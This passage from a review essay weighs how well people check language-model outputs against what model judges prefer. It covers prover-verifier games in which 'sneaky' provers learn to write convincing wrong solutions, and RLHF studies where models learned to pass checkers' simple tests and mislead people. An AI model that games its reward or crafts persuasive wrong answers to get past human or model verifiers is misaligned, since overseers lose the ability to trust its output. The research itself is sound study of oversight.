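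That preference combines the choices of two groups. About half of the 69 readers, who had backgrounds in machine learning or related subjects, knew how each abstract was produced, and they chose the model-edited one 55% of the time. The others didn't know, and they showed no significant preference among the human-written, model-written and model-edited versions. A good part of the preference therefore seems to be for the idea of an author getting help from a model rather than for the resulting prose.

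Readers who were not told an abstract's origin could hardly have acted on it, because they guessed it correctly in 35 of 98 cases, about the rate expected by chance. They recognised only 3 of the 33 abstracts written entirely by a model.

Before choosing among the three abstracts, each reader had examined one of them closely. Readers picked that abstract only 22% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. Perhaps they noticed faults in it that they would have missed with a quick look, which is all they gave the other two. If so, people's preference for a text depends on how carefully they have read it.

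Miletić and Falk's experts also liked model-edited passages, but mainly for how they read. On a scale from −2 to 2, their preference for the edited version averaged 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement. For trustworthiness it averaged 0.08, which was not quite statistically significant. The paper also notes that models often remove references when asked to improve a text. Removing references can make a passage read more smoothly while giving a careful reader less to check.

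These results are evidence against the idea that people and language models simply have opposite tastes. They don't show whether model editing makes text easier or harder for people to check, because neither experiment asked readers to find errors.

### Four layouts for the same solution

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 undergraduates ten solutions to arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school-level questions. Nine of the ten solutions each contained a different kind of error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a faulty unit conversion. Students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

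Each student saw all ten solutions in one of four formats:

- **Ordinary text** presents the reasoning as a series of paragraphs with their calculations.
- **Interactive text** shows one step at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth.
- **Interactive pseudo-code** turns each step into a line resembling a computer program, which the student can run line by line while watching the values change.
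- **An interactive graph** draws the quantities as boxes and joins them with lines that represent the operations.

A model produced all four formats from the same reasoning. The three interactive ones kept the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour throughout.

| Format | Verdicts correct | Errors located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
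| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. Accuracy therefore mostly reflects how willing students were to reject a solution. Each student saw only one correct solution, so there were only about 31 judgments of correct solutions per format. That is too few to tell whether the interactive formats helped students spot errors or just made them more likely to reject any solution.

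The share of errors located is much better evidence, because a student can suspect an error without knowing which step is wrong. Students with the graph located 85.2% of errors, compared with 66.1% for those with ordinary text. Students located significantly more errors with each of the three interactive formats than with ordinary text, but accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three.

The results for time are less convincing, because no two formats differed significantly and individual times varied widely. The paper also reports an identical overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, which can hardly be right for all three.

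Students' opinions broadly matched their performance, which gives some support to using preference as a guide to what helps readers. Ordinary text got the lowest ratings and the worst results, and the graph got the highest ratings for helping students understand solutions and identify errors. However, students who used interactive text were the keenest to study with their format again, although it had the lowest accuracy of the three interactive formats. Each student saw only one of the four formats, so their ratings weren't direct comparisons.

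### An article, an excerpt or a model's explanation

An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a clearer difference between what people preferred and what they could check. They asked 162 people to check facts that a model had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and a model had written those too, under instructions to make them plausible.

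One group of 54 people had the full article. Another had the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked as closest to the answer's wording. The last group had a model's explanation of the answer but not the article.

Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the passages and 80.8% with the explanation, and these differences weren't significant. The explanation saved a lot of time, but the groups differed greatly in how many answers they accepted, so overall accuracy alone doesn't show whether the explanation did harm.

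The published averages are enough to estimate how often each group accepted a wrong answer. Let *r* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong ones. With 30% of answers wrong:

> acceptance = 0.7 × r + 0.3 × w
>
> accuracy = 0.7 × r + 0.3 × (1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives:

> w = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the explanation group, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 60%. The last two columns of the table are estimates of this kind.

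| Support | Time per answer | Accuracy | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 60% |

People given the explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people given the article. Their overall accuracy held up because they accepted nearly every answer and 70% of the answers were right. If right and wrong answers had been equally common, the same behaviour would have made them accurate about 69% of the time, compared with 82% for each of the other two groups.

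By the same calculation, people did as well with the passages as with the full article, and were about 13 seconds faster. With the passages, they caught slightly more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, possibly because three paragraphs sometimes left out information they needed. People with the article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation when checking lists and summaries, but the form of support made no significant difference to accuracy for short facts such as a location.

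People nevertheless rated the explanation 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness, significantly higher than the article's 4.1. They were also as confident in their verdicts as the other groups. Anyone who chose between these tools by their usefulness ratings would have picked the explanation, even though people missed the most errors with it.

The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions, though. The prompt told the model to justify each answer, even a wrong one, although the model sometimes generated arguments against wrong answers anyway. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had good reason to trust the explanation, and they had no article to compare it with. Explanations might do much less harm if the prompt allowed the model to disagree with the answer and participants could see the source text alongside the explanation.

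### Comparing judges' preferences with human checking

The experiments on checking cover some of the features that model judges respond to much better than others.

| Feature | Model judges | People checking for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Some reward padding, but the evidence on length conflicts | Explanations didn't help students; no test of padding |
| Separated steps | Often prefer Markdown | Interactive steps helped; no test of plain headings or bullets |
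| Links to sources | Favour varied sources but overlook broken references | Passages from the source helped; no test of citations alone |
| Stated uncertainty | Usually penalise hedges | Some evidence that hedges help |
| Dense wording | Some favour complex words, others barely respond | Small differences in predicted reading time; no test of error detection |

None of these experiments shows that people get worse at checking the same content when it is presented in a way that language-model judges reward. The most likely conflict is over hedging, because judges penalise it but it may help people.

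#### Length

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation makes an answer easier to check, using 19 undergraduates and 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. Students judged correctly whether an answer was right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the model's reasoning.

That difference is four verdicts out of 152, which is too small to show that the reasoning did harm. The students could work out many of the problems themselves, so an explanation had little to add. Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that explanations can raise people's confidence in wrong answers even when the explanations add no information. This is closer to the worry about padding, but being more confident in a wrong answer isn't the same as failing to find its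 error.

Shorter text isn't always easier to check. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite solutions in simpler language and remove redundancy, then asked three small models to judge whether the answers were correct. They split the right answers and the wrong answers by whether a model had judged them correctly without seeing the reasoning, and gave the four resulting groups equal weight in the score. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect checking scores 1.

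On GSM8K, simplifying the solutions lowered this score by 0.06 to 0.08, perhaps because it removed repeated numbers that the checkers needed. On harder problems, simplifying sometimes raised the score and sometimes lowered it, but the effect was small. People might respond differently, since they get tired and, as the mouse-tracking study found, tend to skip the later part of a response. But nobody in these experiments asked people to find errors in padded solutions.

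#### Separated steps

Zhou and colleagues' results don't justify the judges' preference for Markdown, because the ordinary text in their experiment already broke the reasoning into steps. The interactive formats added a way to move through those steps, colours for the quantities and a summary of the problem alongside. The experiment can't separate the effects of these additions, and bullets or headings provide none of them.

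Zhu and colleagues tested a format closer to Markdown by having a model rewrite solutions as numbered steps. The model checkers' score fell by 0.02 to 0.05 on GSM8K, the problem set Zhou and colleagues also used, and results elsewhere were mixed. This is weak evidence about people, since the checkers were models, but it suggests that numbering the steps isn't enough to make solutions easier to check.

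Soumik's two annotators only stated a preference, so that test can't show how presentation affects people's ability to check an answer. Headings may well help someone find the calculation in a long answer. They could also make a bad answer look organised, so a reader might put less effort into checking it.

#### Links to sources

People did much better with passages from the article than with a model's account of it. That supports giving checkers source text, but it is weak evidence on whether citations help, because a citation is useful for checking only if the reader can find the source and reads it. Model judges seem to overlook this, since they favoured answers with more varied sources but didn't reliably penalise references that didn't lead to a source.

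Making evidence easier to reach may help a little. *HANSEL* (2026) presents an interactive tool that shows people evidence for the answers of web agents, models that carry out tasks on websites. People who used it judged 82.1% of answers correctly, against 75.0% with the baseline. Their accuracy was about seven points higher on both right and wrong answers, but they still missed roughly a third of the wrong ones. The overall difference wasn't statistically significant. The percentages could come from as few as 28 verdicts on right answers and 28 on wrong ones, in which case the gain on wrong answers would be two verdicts.

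Researchers can also link an answer to its evidence with highlighting. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlights the facts in a question and the parts of its answer that rely on them. Researchers measured how well people checked right and wrong answers, then used those rates to estimate their accuracy on 17 datasets:

> accuracy = share of answers that are right × human accuracy on right answers + share that are wrong × human accuracy on wrong answers

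Highlights raised the estimate by 3.33 points on average, but this doesn't show that they help people catch errors. Most of the models' answers were right, so the estimate depends mostly on how well people recognise right answers. If 90% of answers were right, and highlights made people 5 points better at accepting those but 10 points worse at catching the wrong ones, the estimate would still rise by 3.5 points (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10).

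#### Stated uncertainty

If hedges help people notice mistakes, judges that mark them down are penalising something useful. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which first-person hedging phrases lowered people's trust in an AI system and made their answers more accurate. This is the best evidence of a conflict between what judges reward and what helps readers, but the experiment tested phrases that tell readers the system is fallible, not the heavy use of "may" and "suggests" in a paper.

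Hedges can help readers in two ways. They can make readers more cautious in general, which is useful when readers accept too much, as the people given a model's explanation did. They can also help readers tell wrong answers from right ones, if they appear mainly on the wrong ones. The second effect is more valuable, but it requires a model that can predict its own errors to some extent.

Zhu and colleagues found little sign that the models they tested were less confident in their wrong answers. They ranked each model's answers by its confidence, rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain, and varied how many they rewrote. If low confidence had marked the wrong answers, hedging some of the answers should have worked better than hedging all or none. In most cases it didn't, and the best improvement in the model checkers' score was usually below 0.02.

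Expressing doubt about specific points worked better. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues compared each solution with several alternatives and rewrote it to point out where the solutions disagreed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and flagged the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. These rewrites added information, so they changed more than the presentation. The checkers were again models, but a person could also benefit, because a warning about one step shows where to look.

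A judge that marked down the plain sales answer at the beginning for sounding unsure would be penalising the most useful sentence in it.

#### Dense wording

Model-edited prose tends to use longer words, which might make it harder to read. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) compared 496 news articles by people with rewrites by GPT-5.6 Terra, which was told to keep all the facts. They trained a smaller model on eye-tracking recordings of people reading other texts, then used it to predict how long readers would spend on each word. They did not measure anyone's reading time on the articles themselves.

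| Measure | Human article | Model rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted time for the whole text | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Number of words | 511 | 496 |
| Average word length | 4.95 letters | 5.25 letters |

The rewrites should take slightly longer to read per word but slightly less time overall, because they are shorter. They use rarer words, but those words are easier to predict from the preceding text. Judges also seem to reward predictability, so here their preferences may coincide with what makes reading easier.

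The predicted difference of 3.5 milliseconds per word is much smaller than the predictor's typical error of 15 to 16 milliseconds on texts that people had actually read, but random errors average out over 496 pairs, and errors common to both versions of an article cancel. However, the predictor was trained on newspaper articles, a novel and encyclopaedia entries. If it consistently mispredicts reading times for model-written prose, a larger sample won't correct the error.

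Even if the predictions are right, saving 1.5 seconds on a two-minute article hardly matters to someone checking it, though larger differences in difficulty might. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that making explanations easier to follow reduced people's reliance on wrong predictions. This suggests that very dense wording can hinder checking, but the rewritten news articles weren't especially dense and contained no planted errors for readers to find.

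## What training does to how easily people can check an output

In the experiments on checking, people read existing texts. Training changes the texts a model writes, so a judge's preference that is too slight to matter in one comparison can shape nearly every answer.

### How training enlarges a small preference

To train on preferences, developers often use a reward model, a model judge that learns from recorded choices to score each answer. They then train the main model to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

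Suppose the reward model adds a fixed bonus to any answer with a list, and the penalty has weight β. If nothing else about the answers matters, the model with the best balance of score and penalty has:

> new odds of using a list = old odds × exp(bonus ÷ β)

Suppose a list earns a bonus of 0.3. Under the standard formula for turning scores into choices, a judge with this bonus would pick the version with a list 57% of the time, which is also how often Soumik's two readers picked Markdown. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of a list by about 20, so a model that began with lists in half its answers would end with them in 95%.

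Even if a reward model matched a mild human preference for lists perfectly, training against it could still produce lists in nearly all the cases where people would rather not have one. In practice, training usually stops well short of this extreme.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how few biased examples it takes to give a reward model such a preference. They started with about 71,600 pairs of answers, removed those that contained the formatting under test, and added a few in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They then tested each reward model on 200 pairs that differed only in that formatting.

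| Biased pairs added | Chose the version with bold text | Chose the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The biased pairs made up 0.70% of the data, or about 500 pairs at most. They were the only pairs that involved the formatting, and they all favoured it, which helps explain how so few could have an effect. In ordinary data, some pairs would favour the answer without the formatting. But ordinary data can be biased too. In the human votes from Chatbot Arena that Zhang and colleagues examined, 39% of the preferred answers contained lists, compared with 32% of the rejected ones.

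Zhang and colleagues then used the biased reward models to train Llama-3-8B. For each of 59,000 prompts, the model wrote five answers, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and training made answers like the best one more likely. Llama already used a lot of bold text and lists, and this training made it use more. In the plotted results, the share of answers with bold text ranges only from about 40% to 65%, and the share with lists from 58% to 70%, so the shift was much smaller than the formula's limit. Zhang and colleagues argue that models exploit formatting because it is easier to change than an answer's quality.

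They also report that GPT-4 favours emojis and links, while people don't. For links, this contrast looks rather weak in their figures. Links appeared in 1.20% of the answers people preferred and 1.08% of those they rejected, compared with 1.58% and 1.32% for GPT-4.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj et al. found that, on average, the stylistic features they studied correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). These are only correlations, but training on that reward model would probably encourage features that people mildly dislike. A judge that preferred model prose to expert prose would pose the same risk.

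### Training for correct answers alone

In subjects where a program can check answers, a developer can ignore style and reward only correctness, but the model's solutions may become hard to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school-level arithmetic problems. The model became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, often repeated the work using different methods, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

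OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes an experiment in which paid checkers had 45 seconds to judge each solution from different stages of a model's training. As training went on, the checkers became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

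Some of those errors may not be failures of checking. The instructions were to judge the whole solution, but the correct labels seem to depend only on the final answer. A careful reader who rejected a right answer because the steps made no sense could therefore have been marked wrong.

Even so, this result is important because the reward depended only on the final answer, not on a judge's taste. The model therefore had no incentive to keep its text readable. Replacing a biased judge with a perfect answer key would remove the bias without making the output easy to check.

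### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues wanted a training method that would keep solutions checkable. They call the model that writes solutions the prover, and the weaker model that scores them the verifier. A prover's solutions are checkable if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the prover gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including any that another prover of the same type might write to fool it.

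Each condition is easy to meet alone, since a verifier can avoid rejecting correct solutions by accepting everything, or be perfectly sound by rejecting everything. The people who checked news facts with only a model's explanation came close to accepting everything.

Soundness is a much stronger requirement than high accuracy on ordinary mistakes. A verifier might catch every mistake a model makes by accident and still accept a wrong solution that a model has learned to make convincing.

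Neither people nor neural networks can meet these conditions perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues look for a prover that is usually correct, and a verifier that usually accepts its correct solutions and resists a limited set of attacks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a similar approach to a person checking an answer from a fixed model. It allows for the person accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, and puts a separate bound on each mistake.

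### The helpful and sneaky provers

To train for both conditions, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game in which one model plays two roles. Its prompt tells it to be either helpful, which means writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or sneaky, which means writing convincing solutions with a wrong answer. Each round has two phases:

1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
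2. They train the prover in both roles against that verifier, using different problems from those in the first phase.

Both models are then reset to their starting state, and the new solutions are added to the verifier's training data. In the next round, the verifier therefore trains on examples of the tricks that fooled it in the previous one.

The prover's reward depends on whether it did its assigned job and on how convincing the solution was. In the table, *s* is how far the verifier's score was above the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role.

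| Solution | Verifier's score above average | Average or below |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful role, correct answer | +*s* | −1 |
| Helpful role, wrong answer | −*s* | −1 |
| Sneaky role, wrong answer | +*s* | −1 |
| Sneaky role, correct answer | −*s* | −1 |

Oddly, under these rules a helpful prover gets −1 for a correct solution that fails to convince, but only −0.3 for a wrong solution that scores 0.3 above average.

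The theory behind the game instead requires any solution that fits the prover's role to earn more than any that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, under this rule and if provers could produce any solution, the game has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness hold. Soundness is necessary because if the verifier accepted even one wrong solution, the sneaky prover could gain by switching to it, so the outcome wouldn't be stable. The proof gives no guarantee in practice, because real models can't produce every possible solution and training may never reach a stable outcome.

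The researchers also tried a reward that followed the theory more closely, and it worked worse. They suspect that the two roles settled into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics. Throughout training with this reward, a very small model could easily distinguish helpful from sneaky solutions. With the reward in the table, it could do so in the first round but did little better than guessing by the last. Differences in presentation can therefore undermine a verifier's training, much as they undermine a comparison between unmatched texts.

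The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution got Shawna's age right and then wrote 5 × 9 = 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, did the remaining steps correctly and got 75. The second mistake is harder to see because its arithmetic is correct.

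The verifier also became harder to fool. New sneaky provers trained to attack verifiers from later rounds generally needed more training to succeed. Larger verifiers resisted better, and after the first round of the game, those with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack within the 8,000 training steps allowed.

### Legibility carries over to people

The main human experiment used 75 paid checkers. Each saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements, more than 200 per person.

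As the rounds progressed, people working under time pressure became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. The only checker in the training was a small model with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. Although the prover was not trained on human opinions of its writing, the text that suited the small model was also easier for people to check.

This is the main evidence against the idea that models and people need opposite things from a text. One likely reason is that neither a small model nor a hurried person can easily solve the problem alone, so both rely on the written steps. In OpenAI's example, the original model's solution to the age problem is two short lines. The solution from the fifth round is longer and states each relationship before doing the calculation. Zhu and colleagues found that simplifying similar solutions made them harder for models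 to check, and cutting the repetition from this one might well have the same effect.

Despite the improvement over the rounds, the helpful prover's final solutions were only about as easy for people to check as the original model's. The game therefore let the model become more accurate without making its solutions harder to check.

The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. People seemed to get worse at spotting them in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot in which ten checkers had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the trend. If the trend is real, wrong solutions that fooled the small verifier were also good at fooling people, which is both a warning and further evidence of carry-over.

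The carry-over also depended on the verifier's size. Training went well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive filler. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings were the cause.

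This matters for ordinary model judges, which are often about as capable as the models they judge. Most also haven't had several rounds of training on deliberately misleading answers with known labels. When Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for a high verifier score, human accuracy didn't change significantly from round to round. The test is weak evidence because it was part of the same flawed pilot, but its setup is the closest to simply training a model to get high scores from a judge.

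The human result is encouraging for a verifier that has learned to recognise correct work and resist tricks, but much less so for a judge trained only on other people's preferences. It comes from one set of school-level problems and models from 2024, so it is hard to know how well it would hold for current models on work that few people can check.

### The legibility tax and a separate translator

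The model was less accurate when trained with the game, which made its solutions checkable, than when trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the original results at about 60% and 80% respectively, and this 20-point gap is the legibility tax. OpenAI describes the improvement from the game as half of the possible gain, which would mean that the model started at around 40%.

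Some of the tax may come from the training method rather than from a basic conflict between accuracy and clarity. The prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, so pressure to explain clearly also affected how it solved the problem. The reward also penalized correct but unconvincing solutions harshly, which may have added to the tax. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to find the answer and another to turn its work into a readable solution.

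Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They first trained a solver only to reach correct answers, then left it unchanged while they trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. The translator had two roles, as in the original game. In the faithful role, it had to keep the solver's answer and write a convincing solution. In the sneaky role, it had to argue for a wrong answer, and it received the correct one so that it could avoid it.

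Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. The original definition requires the prover to be correct on every problem, which mixes skill at solving with clarity of explanation. Theirs requires only that the verifier accept a solution when its answer is correct. When the solver was wrong, the faithful translator lost points if its version of the solution was especially convincing, which should discourage it from making errors look good.

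| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained by the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time on 1,024 test problems, so the system lost almost no accuracy. But this doesn't show that its solutions were easier to check. A translator that copied the solver's text word for word would have scored 57.0%.

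The evidence on legibility is limited. Kim and Lee observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. The sneaky translator also needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the results, which is the most important gap in the evidence.

The older method also did much worse in Kim and Lee's study than in the original, falling about 35 points behind the solver instead of 20. They point out that their version of it could not reason before writing its solution, which may have caused part of the loss. Their solver and translator started from Llama 2, a 2023 model, and their verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. A current model that reasons privately before it answers might lose much less accuracy, even without a translator.

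The basic idea still looks good, because a translator can work on its presentation without making the solver worse at mathematics, and a developer could add one to a finished system. A timed experiment like Kirchner and colleagues' could show whether a translator also helps readers catch the solver's mistakes.

### Training against human judges

Human readers can be exploited as well as model judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people checked a model's work before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people are likely to approve.

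For the programming task, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot, people usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded the language model for passing the two easiest tests available for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

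Ten students with experience in Python then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. In the other task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them.

| Task and source of reward | Human errors before → after | Wrong outputs accepted before → after |
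|---|---|---|
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions, past judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs after the model was trained, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. They spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the rise in approvals. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model's programs, but with so few people the increase in errors was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

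The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions, which divide a program into named parts, and more complicated control flow. Students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, and the model had learned to write programs that passed simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

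The question-answering results have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passages. Because the model being trained had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, training could reward little except persuasive arguments.

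Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. They didn't repeat the human experiment. When they reintroduced the missing information problem but kept their other changes, accuracy was near chance but the exploitation didn't return, so the newer model or its reasoning must explain part of the difference.

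In a reply included in Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to read a long source. That situation is reasonable to study, but studying it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

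The programming result holds up better. About 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues think these flaws could explain part of the effect, but would be "somewhat surprised" if they explained most of it. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on true correctness misled people much less often when the models' answers were wrong. If those models had the same length limits, the limits can't explain the whole effect.

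This can be consistent with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training for correctness made solutions harder to check, because the two studies made different comparisons. Kirchner and colleagues compared a model trained for correctness with the same model at an earlier stage, while Wen and colleagues compared a model trained for correctness with one trained on an imitation of human checking. Training for correctness could make outputs harder to check than before and still do less harm than training a model to pass the checks people use.

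The programming experiment is fairly good evidence that human approval is an unsafe target for training too. If people check programs with two or three simple tests, rewarding a model for writing programs that pass simple tests will make those checks less informative. Replacing a model judge with human judges wouldn't prevent this, because the model being trained could learn to exploit the habits of either.

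### Reasoning traces as training data

Reasoning models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a trace, before they answer. Developers often train smaller "student" models to imitate these traces. A trace can therefore be useful for training whether or not a judge likes it or a person can follow it.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, compared four kinds of trace for questions about events that overlap in time. A typical question gives a list of someone's jobs and dates, then asks where else that person worked while employed at a certain university. The traces were:

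- the full reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model known for very long traces, on questions it had answered correctly
- summaries of that reasoning by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of the reasoning, also by GPT-4o-mini
- short traces produced by fixed rules, which name the relation in time and quote the relevant fact.

The researchers trained four student models on each of the four kinds of trace. R1's full traces produced the most accurate students for every model except Qwen3-8B. The short rule-based traces produced the least accurate students.

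People rated the traces in almost the opposite order. A hundred participants, 25 for each kind of trace, read five examples and gave ratings from 1 to 5. Lower is better in the last three rows of the table.

| Rating | R1's full trace | Summary | Explanation | Rule-based trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Helped explain the conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
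| Had no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1's traces averaged 3.39 across all the interpretability questions and 4.59 across the three measures of mental workload. The paper calls the individual figures medians, but such precise values look more like averages. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports the same ratings and finds that the differences between R1's traces and the rule-based ones are statistically significant. Both papers use the same 100 people, so they count as one human experiment.

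This contrast doesn't show that model judges prefer traces people find confusing, because no judge scored the traces. The researchers trained student models to reproduce the traces, then measured whether the models' answers were correct.

A trace can help a student model even when its content is wrong. Bhambri and colleagues trained models on correct final answers paired with deliberately incorrect rule-based traces. Qwen3-1.7B answered 63.9% of questions about time correctly after this training, compared with 52.9% after training on correct traces and 60.3% after training without traces. They suggest that the model learned the structure of the trace and ignored its meaning.

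The advantage of incorrect traces wasn't consistent. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with correct traces than with incorrect ones (82.0% against 79.3%), and on a set of real search queries, correct traces helped both tested models more than incorrect ones did. The experiments show only that a correct trace isn't always better training material.

People rated R1's traces as tiring and hard to follow, but nobody measured whether they could find an error in one. The summaries were easier to read, but an error could be harder to find in a summary that left out the step where R1 went wrong.

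To compare the three uses of a trace directly, researchers would need to take one set of traces, put errors in some of them, and then have model judges score the set, have people check it under a time limit, and train student models on it.

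## Attempts to correct model judges

Training can amplify a judge's preferences, so developers have good reason to correct a judge before using its scores. Some methods adjust the scores afterwards. Others change the judge's instructions, hide the presentation from it, or fit its verdicts to a sample of human ones. Most weaken the preference they target, but they can also make the judge worse at recognising a better answer. None of the studies below tests whether people find it easier to check the texts that a corrected judge favours.

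### Setting the length difference to zero

The length-controlled AlpacaEval of Dubois and colleagues corrects the scores without changing the judge. A regression estimates how far the judge's choices between a model's answers and the reference model's depend on the model, the prompt and the difference in length. In simplified form:

> log odds of choosing the model's answer = model effect + prompt effect + c × length difference

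To correct the score, the researchers keep the estimated effects of the model and the prompt but set the length difference to zero. The regression then predicts how often the judge would choose the model's answers if they were as long as the reference answers.

Suppose the model effect is −0.2, the prompt effect is zero, the length coefficient c is 0.6, and the model's answers are one unit longer than the reference answers. The log odds are then 0.4, so the judge chooses the model's answers 60% of the time. If the length difference is set to zero, the log odds fall to −0.2 and the judge chooses the model's answers 45% of the time.

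This correction treats all the credit the judge gives for length as bias. If people also value length, and their preference is worth 0.3 on the same scale, only the other 0.3 is bias. Removing only that would give a win rate of about 52%, so the full correction turns a narrow win into a loss. Maia Polo and colleagues argue more generally that corrections should be relative to human preferences, because removing credit for something that both people and judges value can widen the gap between them.

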